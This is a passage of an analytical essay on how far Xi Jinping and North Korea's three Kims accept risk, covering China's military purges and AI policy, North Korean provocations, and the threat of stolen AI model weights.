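"Struggle" is harder to classify because Xi applies it to foreign policy too. In a 2019 speech to young officials, he named Taiwan, Hong Kong and diplomacy among the areas where they would need to struggle. The history resolution warns that constant concessions only invite more bullying. But in the 2019 speech, Xi also told officials to choose their methods and timing carefully, and to struggle on just grounds, to their own advantage and with restraint.

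That maxim goes back to Mao, and it is a poor guide to China's behavior. In November 1978, three months before China invaded Vietnam, the body that commands China's armed forces told units on the border to follow it, according to Xiaoming Zhang.

If Xi has told the public for years that concessions bring humiliation, his language may still make it harder for him to back down in a crisis. Jason Kelly (2024) urges American officials to study how the party's story about its right to rule is changing and what that implies for the use of force. Xi's language may also be mostly a response to events, since his talk of struggle grew after the United States imposed tariffs and technology restrictions in 2018. The language is good evidence of how he manages the party but weak evidence of how he would handle a rival.

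### How personal is Xi's rule?

The purge of the army is the strongest recent evidence of Xi's personal power. On August 28, 2026, Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli lost their seats on the state Central Military Commission. That left Xi and one other active member on a body that once had seven (AsiaOne, 2026, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*). The commission still had only two members after the party expelled 33 people on October 29 (Mann, 2026, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*). Zhang Shengmin, the general who led the purges, has since joined the Politburo (Wright, 2026, *China's Military Purges Accelerate*).

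Civilian officials have been removed too. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* that the former party chief of Xinjiang and a senior financial regulator lost their seats in the legislature in June, along with six generals.

The table applies Weeks's eight questions to Xi.

| Question, in brief | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
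| Does high office depend on his favor? | His allies filled the party's top committee in 2022 | Yes |
| Is the Politburo a rubber stamp? | Members rarely dissent in public, but they meet in secret | Probably |
| Does he control the security forces? | He heads the military commission and has removed most of its members | Yes |
| Does he choose the party's top body? | Prominent figures from outside his circle left it in 2022 | Yes |
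| Did the first leader's successor come from his family or group? | Mao's successor was not a relative, and Xi has named no heir | No |
| Has he disrupted the military hierarchy? | Five of the seven commission seats are empty | Yes |
| Has the regime jailed or killed dissenting officers? | It has jailed many, though officially for corruption | Probably |
| If he came from the military, has he shut officers out? | He made his career as a civilian | Doesn't apply |

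Xi scores four out of seven (57 percent) if only the firm answers are counted, and six (86 percent) if the probable ones are included. Both scores are above the cut-off of about one half, so China now counts as a personalist dictatorship on this measure. The seventh answer has become firmer because in September the government accused two top generals of disloyalty as well as corruption (Ruberry 2026, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*).

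An American president could also score four out of seven, but Xi faces no independent court or contested election, and he has emptied the military command, which no American president has done.

Xi probably fell below the cut-off in his first few years, when he worked with a Politburo that earlier leaders had helped to choose. His personal power has grown a great deal since. By Colgan and Weeks's estimates, personal rule should multiply the yearly risk of starting a dispute by about 1.6. An increase of that size would be hard to detect in one country over a decade, so the absence of a war under Xi is only weak evidence against their estimates.

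The purge could raise or lower the risk of war. It removes people who might have argued against attacking Taiwan, but also the commanders who would have to carry out the attack. Acting or unconfirmed officers hold many senior posts, according to observers cited in CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were also among the last senior officers who had seen combat, both against Vietnam. In the short run, an army in this condition gives Xi a good reason to wait. Over a longer period, generals who are afraid to bring him bad news make a serious miscalculation more likely.

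### China's AI policy

The revolution may matter for AI mainly because of the state it left behind. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* credits the revolution with centralizing a weak and fragmented country and helping to make China a superpower. A state like that can mobilize money, engineers and electricity for AI whether or not its leader takes risks.

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. A safety framework issued that September under the internet regulator's guidance lists loss of human control among the possible harms. The framework is not binding, but it shows that Chinese officials recognize the danger.

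Binding rules deal mostly with more immediate problems. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025 regulators published draft rules that would require a person to take over from a companion chatbot if a user threatened suicide. An amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for monitoring AI risks. Many of these rules also protect the party by restricting political content. A government that tightly controls what chatbots say about Tiananmen Square may still be careless about how its companies train new models.

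The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These deadlines could lead companies and local officials to deploy systems before they are reliable. But putting AI into factories and hospitals is ordinary industrial policy, and Xi has tried to restrain some of the enthusiasm. In July 2025, worried about waste rather than dangerous AI, he asked whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

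China's chip policy is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. Officials steered companies away from certain Nvidia chips in 2025, and in January 2026 they initially held up the more powerful H200 at customs, although the United States had agreed to sell it. A government that wanted above all to reach advanced AI first would probably have bought every chip it could instead of prioritizing self-sufficiency.

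The leadership's boldest move was to restrict exports of rare earths, which risked a serious trade war but was reversible. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on these metals, which are used in magnets, chipmaking equipment and weapons, with special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips and military AI. President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea, and China suspended the new controls for a year.

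Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is done mainly by companies. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. These companies risk losing access to American models, and a distilled model may not keep the original's safety training. Beijing benefits if they succeed, but its tolerance of a cheap way to catch up provides little evidence of Xi's own attitude to danger.

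China has been active in international AI talks where the commitments are light. It signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. The proposal is good diplomacy and involves little sacrifice. But in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

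| Item | Best classification |
|---|---|
| Xi's 2025 warning and the safety framework | Caution, mostly in words |
| Labels, chatbot rules and the cybersecurity law | Caution about the public and politics |
| AI Plus adoption targets | Neither, with some risk from the deadlines |
| Xi's question about provincial investment | Neither; he was worried about waste |
| Discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips | Caution about dependence, at the cost of speed |
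| Rare-earth export controls | Risk acceptance, though in trade |
| Distillation of American models | Neither, as far as the leadership is concerned |
| International proposals and declarations | Neither |

The one clear gamble in this list was not about AI safety, and nothing in the list looks like a leader knowingly accepting a high chance of disaster to get ahead. But China's leaders have had a fairly easy test so far, because American companies have stayed in front. A government gives up little by warning about loss of control when its companies are not the first to run into it. The harder choice would come if a Chinese developer were about to take the lead and officials had reason to think its model was unsafe.

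Being behind tempts developers to cut corners, as it does the weaker teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If Chinese companies did so to catch up, their position in the race would be enough to explain it.

### Gambler or planner?

Scholars who see Xi as a risk-taker tend to emphasize either his insecurity or his ambition. Erin Baggott Carter argues in Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* that threats from other members of the elite push him to start conflicts abroad to rally the public behind him. She estimates that such motives may account for up to 40 percent of the conflict China initiates with the United States. Since the two countries have not fought each other in decades, most of that conflict must be far milder than anything on Fravel's list.

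Jude Blanchette, in his 2021 essay *Xi's Gamble*, puts more weight on ambition. He thinks Xi sees a window of 10 to 15 years for China to take advantage of changes in technology and world politics, and is hurrying to use it. This argument fits AI better than Baggott Carter's because it gives Xi a reason to race even when nobody at home is threatening him.

Fravel (2023), in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, finds that Chinese leaders have rarely if ever started a conflict purely as a diversion. The state has other ways to manage public anger, including censorship and the police. But he warns that leaders who feel weak become more sensitive to foreign challenges and may lash out to deter them. Timothy Heath (2023), in *Could Beijing Risk a Diversionary War Against Taiwan?*, describes a similar fear that a leader with few constraints and a worsening position might turn to military adventure.

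Xi has taken large risks at home. He locked down whole cities for almost three years to stop Covid-19, then dropped the policy within weeks, before enough older people had been vaccinated. Abroad, he has usually moved in steps he could stop. China built artificial islands in the South China Sea gradually and has pressed the Philippines with water cannon instead of gunfire. It has also supported Russia's economy during the war in Ukraine while avoiding large, open deliveries of weapons. This record fits a planner better than a gambler, and the AI record also fits a planner.

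A planner could still start a war over Taiwan. In *The Taiwan Temptation*, Oriana Skylar Mastro (2021) worries that Beijing might use force because its growing strength will make an attack look winnable. Fravel's theory instead predicts that China will fight when it believes the island is slipping away. Neither motive requires a leader who enjoys risk. A war could shut down TSMC's factories and change the course of AI more than any decision Xi has yet made about AI itself.

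## Does North Korea's ruling family inherit its founder's appetite for risk?

Kim Il Sung ruled North Korea from its founding in 1948 until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until December 2011, and Kim Jong Il's son Kim Jong Un has ruled since. If a founder's appetite for risk can outlive him, it is likely to do so in a family dictatorship. But political scientists disagree about whether North Korea had a revolution.

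### A guerrilla whom the Soviet Union installed

Kim Il Sung fought Japanese rule as a guerrilla in Manchuria in the 1930s, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz classify him as a former rebel. They date his pursuit of nuclear weapons to 1980–94. They do not classify Kim Jong Il, who continued the program he inherited, as a former rebel. Kim Il Sung is an odd example of their finding because, by their dates, he had governed for about 32 years before he sought the bomb, and leaders who wait that long seldom start. He had the same guerrilla past in 1950 as in 1980, so something else must explain the timing.

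Kim Il Sung's rise to power hardly looks like a revolution. Song and Wright's *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018) describes how the Japanese crushed his guerrillas, who fled to the Soviet Union in late 1940. Many of them then served in the Soviet army's 88th Brigade. The Soviet army drove the Japanese out of northern Korea in 1945, and its commanders wanted Kim to run security because they knew him from the brigade. They disarmed rival Korean militias and perhaps 2,000 Korean communist soldiers who had crossed the border from China. Stalin reportedly edited a draft of North Korea's first constitution.

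But Kim's government did transform the country. In 1946 it took land from landlords, gave it to peasants and nationalized most industry. Whether North Korea counts as revolutionary therefore depends on if a researcher gives more weight to how Kim took power or to what he did afterward.

| Researchers | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Horowitz | Kim Il Sung is a former rebel | A rebel past counts however the leader reached office |
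| Colgan | Not a revolutionary leader, if his rules are read literally | A foreign power installed him after a major war, and he founded a new state |
| Levitsky and Way in 2013, according to Song and Wright | One of 25 revolutionary regimes | Rebellion destroyed the old power structure |
| Lachapelle and colleagues in 2020 | Revolutionary only in checks on doubtful cases | Borderline |
| Levitsky and Way in 2022 | Not on the list of twenty | Foreign control |

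North Korea is one of 13 regimes that Levitsky and Way excluded in 2022 because of foreign control. A reviewer of their book would have kept it in, since Cuba, Vietnam and Angola also depended on foreign powers to some extent. The reviewer also thinks North Korea fully developed the united elite, loyal army and helpless society that the book attributes to revolutions. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* states that every communist regime that survived into this century grew out of violent revolution, which is true only if North Korea counts as revolutionary or is treated as an exception.

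North Korea's official history leaves out most of the Soviet role and credits Kim Il Sung's guerrillas with freeing Korea. It places Kim Jong Il's birth in a secret camp on Mount Paektu, the legendary birthplace of the Korean nation, but Soviet records indicate that he was born at a military camp in the Russian Far East. State media call the family the "Paektu bloodline," so Kim Jong Un claims revolutionary legitimacy by descent, whereas a Chinese party secretary can claim it by continuing Mao's work.

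A partly invented story can still influence people who grow up with it. Song and Wright mention the historian Haruki Wada's theory that North Korea is a "guerrilla state" whose main features come from Kim Il Sung's years as an anti-Japanese fighter. If Wada is right, the founder's habits could persist regardless of who liberated the country.

Kim Il Sung is best classified as a former rebel who led a radical but foreign-installed government. The nuclear findings therefore cover him, but Colgan's findings about revolutionary leaders apply only loosely. His son and grandson are heirs at most, and neither body of research studied heirs.

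### The three Kims compared

The table compares the three rulers on the same measures. The missile counts come from a database that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies compiles for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The database covers missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometers.

| | Kim Il Sung, 1948–94 | Kim Jong Il, 1994–2011 | Kim Jong Un, since 2011 |
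|---|---|---|---|
| Wars entered | Korea, 1950–53; sent pilots to North Vietnam and Egypt | None | Sent troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine from 2024 |
| Deadliest attacks outside war | American spy plane, 1969 (31 dead); bombing in Rangoon, 1983 (21); South Korean airliner, 1987 (115) | Warship *Cheonan*, 2010 (46); Yeonpyeong Island, 2010 (4) | None on this scale |
| Nuclear tests | None | 2 | 4 by 2017 |
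| Missiles tested | 15 | 16 | More than 150 by the end of 2022 |
| Restraint or negotiation | Joint statement with South Korea, 1972; agreements with it, 1991–92 | Plutonium freeze, 1994; no long-range missile tests, 1999–2006 | Summits, 2018–19; no long-range missile tests, 2018–21 |

The invasion of South Korea in June 1950 was by far the biggest gamble any of the three Kims has taken. Shin argues in *The Origins of the Korean War* that Kim Il Sung made the decision himself, thinking he could seize Seoul, detain the South's leaders and negotiate a communist takeover of the whole country. According to Song and Wright, Kim also told Stalin that his own forces would be enough. He kept the Chinese liaison officer away from his battle plans and refused China's offers of help until enemy troops were crossing into the North. By October his army was close to total defeat, and only Chinese intervention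 saved it. Kim apparently expected to win quickly, so the invasion looks more like a former guerrilla's overconfidence than a willingness to accept terrible odds.

After the Korean War, Kim Il Sung sent agents and commandos south. *North Korean Provocative Actions, 1950–2007*, Hannah Fischer's chronology for the Congressional Research Service, gives a reported total of 3,693 armed agents sent between 1954 and 1992, 20 percent of them in 1967 and 1968. That is about 370 a year in those two years and 80 a year in the rest. In January 1968 alone, commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee in Seoul, and North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with 83 men aboard. Neither heir has done anything comparable. The best-known infiltration under Kim Jong Il, by submarine in 1996, involved 26 men.

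The founder's decisions in the 1980s are hard to separate from his son's, because Kim Jong Il was already the designated successor and ran much of the government. A North Korean agent who confessed to planting the bomb on the airliner in 1987 said the order had come from Kim Jong Il. Attributing the two bombings of that decade to him instead of his father would make the two leaders look much more alike.

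Missile tests show the opposite trend. Launches rose from about one a year under Kim Jong Il to roughly 14 a year in Kim Jong Un's first eleven years. BTI, the Bertelsmann Foundation's survey of developing and transition countries, also concludes that the pursuit of nuclear weapons and missiles has accelerated under Kim Jong Un. The trend is partly due to technology. Kim Il Sung had no ballistic missiles to test until his engineers copied Soviet Scuds, so all 15 of his launches date from 1984 or later, and he never had enough plutonium for a nuclear test. His grandson Kim Jong Un inherited factories, engineers and several working designs. An army that relies on missiles also has to test them, and one salvo can add several launches to the count.

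For the same reason, counting attacks and tests together as "provocations" would be misleading. Most test missiles land in the sea and kill nobody, whereas the attempt to kill Park could have started a war. Since 2006 the UN Security Council has also banned North Korea's ballistic missile launches, so the kind of launch that attracted little attention in 1984 now violates international law.

Kim Jong Un's boldest move has been to send soldiers to fight for Russia in its war against Ukraine. He sent about 15,000 from October 2024, and South Korean intelligence estimated in September 2025 that about 2,000 of them had died. Kim himself risked much less than his soldiers did, and less than his grandfather, who had risked the whole state. Ukraine cannot invade North Korea, and in return for the troops Kim received oil, money, military technology and a defense treaty with a nuclear power.

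On balance, the heirs have attacked South Korea and the United States less often and less violently than the founder did, but they have accepted more sanctions and isolation for the sake of weapons.

### Four explanations

The founder's revolutionary outlook is only one possible reason North Korea still takes risks. Its rulers also face few constraints, govern a weak country with powerful enemies, and have nuclear weapons. These explanations make different predictions.

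| Explanation | What we should see | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited revolutionary identity | Heirs keep pursuing the founder's goals, even at great cost | Kim Jong Un gave up unification |
| Personal rule without constraints | Risk-taking rises as the ruler gains power and stays high while he keeps it | Infiltration fell after 1968, while Kim Il Sung's power did not |
| A weak state's strategy for survival | Provocations bring aid or deter attack, and stop when war looks likely | The invasion of 1950 nearly destroyed the state |
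| Protection from nuclear weapons | Deadly attacks increase as the arsenal grows | Most of the worst attacks came before the first nuclear test |

Kim Il Sung's central aim was to unify Korea under communist rule. He fought a war for it and sent agents south, partly to stir up a revolution. At the end of 2023, Kim Jong Un told his party that unification was no longer possible, and he soon had Pyongyang's monument to it demolished. He now calls South Korea a separate and hostile state. This would have been very hard for him to do if he were bound by his grandfather's revolutionary identity. But the change doesn't make him peaceful, since it is easier to threaten South Korea with nuclear weapons if he treats it as a hostile foreign state than if he treats it as part of his own nation.

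The evidence that personal rule explains North Korea's risk-taking is strongest for the 1960s. Song and Wright built a yearly index of personal power from ten indicators of the ruler's control over appointments, the party and the army. North Korea's score rose through the 1950s and 1960s. In 1967 Kim Il Sung purged a group of officials who had opposed building up heavy industry and the military at the same time, and by 1968 the party approved whatever he decided. The infiltration campaign peaked in 1967 and 1968, as Kim removed the last people who might have objected to it. However, the United States was then fighting in Vietnam, which gave Kim another reason to act.

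The index then stayed high until Kim Il Sung died in 1994, although he became less aggressive after the late 1960s. Personal rule also can't fully explain the Korean War, because he still shared power with several factions in 1950. He used the war to weaken them. In December 1950, just before a joint command with the Chinese took effect, he dismissed the leading general of the faction closest to China. Personal rule seems to let a North Korean ruler take large risks, but not to determine when he takes them. It lets him reverse course just as freely, as Kim Jong Un did when he tested long-range missiles in 2017 and then met Donald Trump in 2018.

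Personal rule may also explain why North Korea's heirs differ from China's. Song and Wright find that personal power fell in China after Mao died and in Vietnam after its leader Le Duan died, but not in North Korea after Kim Il Sung died. By the time of Kim's death in 1994, the North Korean party had long since lost the ability to choose anyone but his son. Their data end in 2010, but Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in 2013 and almost certainly ordered his half-brother's murder in 2017, so there is little reason to think that he faces more constraints than his father did.

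Nuclear weapons explain only part of North Korea's risk-taking. Most of its deadliest attacks took place between 1968 and 1987, long before its first nuclear test in 2006. The sinking of the *Cheonan* and the shelling of Yeonpyeong came after two nuclear tests, which fits the idea that the bomb made Kim Jong Il bolder, but his successor has a far larger arsenal and has not repeated either attack. Nuclear weapons may have mattered more in 2024, by making it safer to send troops and shells abroad while a hostile army sat across the border.

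A strategy for survival best explains why the family has sometimes backed down. In 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in a dispute over a tree in the border zone. The United States sent troops, helicopters and bombers to protect the men who cut the tree down, and Kim Il Sung sent a message of regret. In August 2015, after land mines maimed two South Korean soldiers and the two sides exchanged artillery fire, his grandson's government also expressed regret and made a deal. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), by Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, identifies methods the family has used to keep power, including controlling information, buying the loyalty of the elite and manipulating foreign governments. The last of these makes some provocations look like a way to obtain aid.

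Using North Korean newspapers, periodicals and leaders' writings, *Saving Socialism* (2026) argues that the fall of the Soviet Union, the regime's main patron, convinced the leadership to tighten indoctrination and to rely on its own nuclear weapons instead of a foreign power's protection. Fuhrmann and Horowitz expect former rebels to distrust allies in this way, but Kim Jong Il could have learned that distrust just by watching Moscow abandon its clients. The leaders may also have used official writings to justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

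A ruler who cares only about keeping power can look reckless without having any taste for risk. Suppose, for illustration, that Kim has a 90 percent chance of keeping power if he does nothing. A provocation would bring aid that raises this to 97 percent, unless it starts a war, in which case the chance falls to 20 percent. If the probability of war is 5 percent, his chance of keeping power after a provocation is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 20, or about 93 percent. The provocation is the safer choice unless the probability of war exceeds about 9 percent. A timid ruler and a bold one would make the same decision, because the only outcomes are keeping power and losing it, and both would rather keep it, so we could not infer Kim's attitude to risk from his behavior.

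This explanation is hard to disprove, because the regime has survived and any past provocation can look like a successful strategy in hindsight. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the next provocation. North Korea's three rulers can't provide a clean test either, since they come from one family and were unconstrained for nearly all of their time in power since the late 1960s. Still, a survival strategy pursued by an unconstrained ruler fits the record better than an inherited taste for revolution does.

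### North Korea's own AI

North Korea has a small AI research community. Kim Il Sung University has an AI institute, and in February 2025 a state broadcaster showed people there using ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in the country. That March, Kim Jong Un watched a test of attack drones that state media said were equipped with AI, and he said drones and AI should have top priority in modernizing the armed forces. He repeated the point at another drone test in September. State media have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and a drone that recognizes a tank needs far less computing power than a frontier model.

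Frontier models are out of North Korea's reach. A 2017 UN resolution bans selling the country nearly all machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, and American export controls cover the chips. Smugglers can get around both, but electricity is harder to hide or import. South Korea's statistics agency estimates that the North generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year. One large data center drawing a gigawatt around the clock would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, about a third of that.

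Money is probably not the main obstacle. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of most estimates of the country's annual income. If North Korea could spend all of it on Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each, it would have 210,000 of them, about 1.2 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Running them would take about a tenth of the country's electricity. But laundering uses up part of the money, the missile program also needs funds, and nobody could smuggle that many chips unnoticed.

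### Fraud and theft

AI has been most useful to North Korea for crime. For years the government has placed programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and it takes most of their pay. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such workers were using Claude to invent convincing backgrounds, pass technical interviews and do the work. Some seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it, although until recently the scheme needed people with years of training. OpenAI has banned accounts it linked to similar schemes. In 2025 South Korean researchers also found that North Korean hackers had used ChatGPT to help forge a military identity card.

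The cryptocurrency thefts began long before good AI models existed. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, then the largest theft of its kind, mainly by tampering with software that its staff used to approve transfers. The Binance theft was four times as large and took months to prepare. Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. On his account, the theft shows how companies expose themselves by giving AI tools access to valuable systems, but it doesn't show that North Korea has powerful AI.

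These thefts are also weak evidence of risk acceptance. No country has bombed North Korea for stealing cryptocurrency, and further sanctions would do little because it is already under nearly every one available. Hacking therefore offers the government billions of dollars at almost no risk to the ruler.

### A thief or attacker, not a competitor

North Korea can't compete to build frontier AI, but it could affect the race by stealing from whoever is ahead. The hackers who spent months getting into Binance could try the same methods on an AI company to copy a model's weights, which are just files. North Korea is not known to have taken any from a frontier developer. If it did, running the model would take far fewer chips than training it had, and North Korea could use the model for hacking or sell a copy.

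Selling a stolen AI model could make the race more dangerous for everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are known, a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the runner-up got the stolen model and halved the lead, safety would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 75 percent. But the threat of theft could also slow the leader, since Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one reason for delaying its next model.

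An attack on South Korea would have a more immediate effect. The factories there that make most of the memory for AI chips are well within range of the North's missiles. Even a limited war could stop shipments for months and slow both American and Chinese developers. Kim Jong Un is very unlikely to start one for that purpose, because it could end his rule. The danger is that a border clash could escalate, though his record since 2015 suggests that he usually tries to prevent that.

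North Korea has more experience than any other state at spoiling international agreements. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, secretly worked on a bomb, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb. A treaty limiting the size of training runs could still begin without North Korea, because it has too few chips to break any limit that the United States and China would plausibly accept. That would change if training became much cheaper. Rules on protecting model weights are more urgent, and their drafters would have to assume that North Korean hackers will try to steal the weights.
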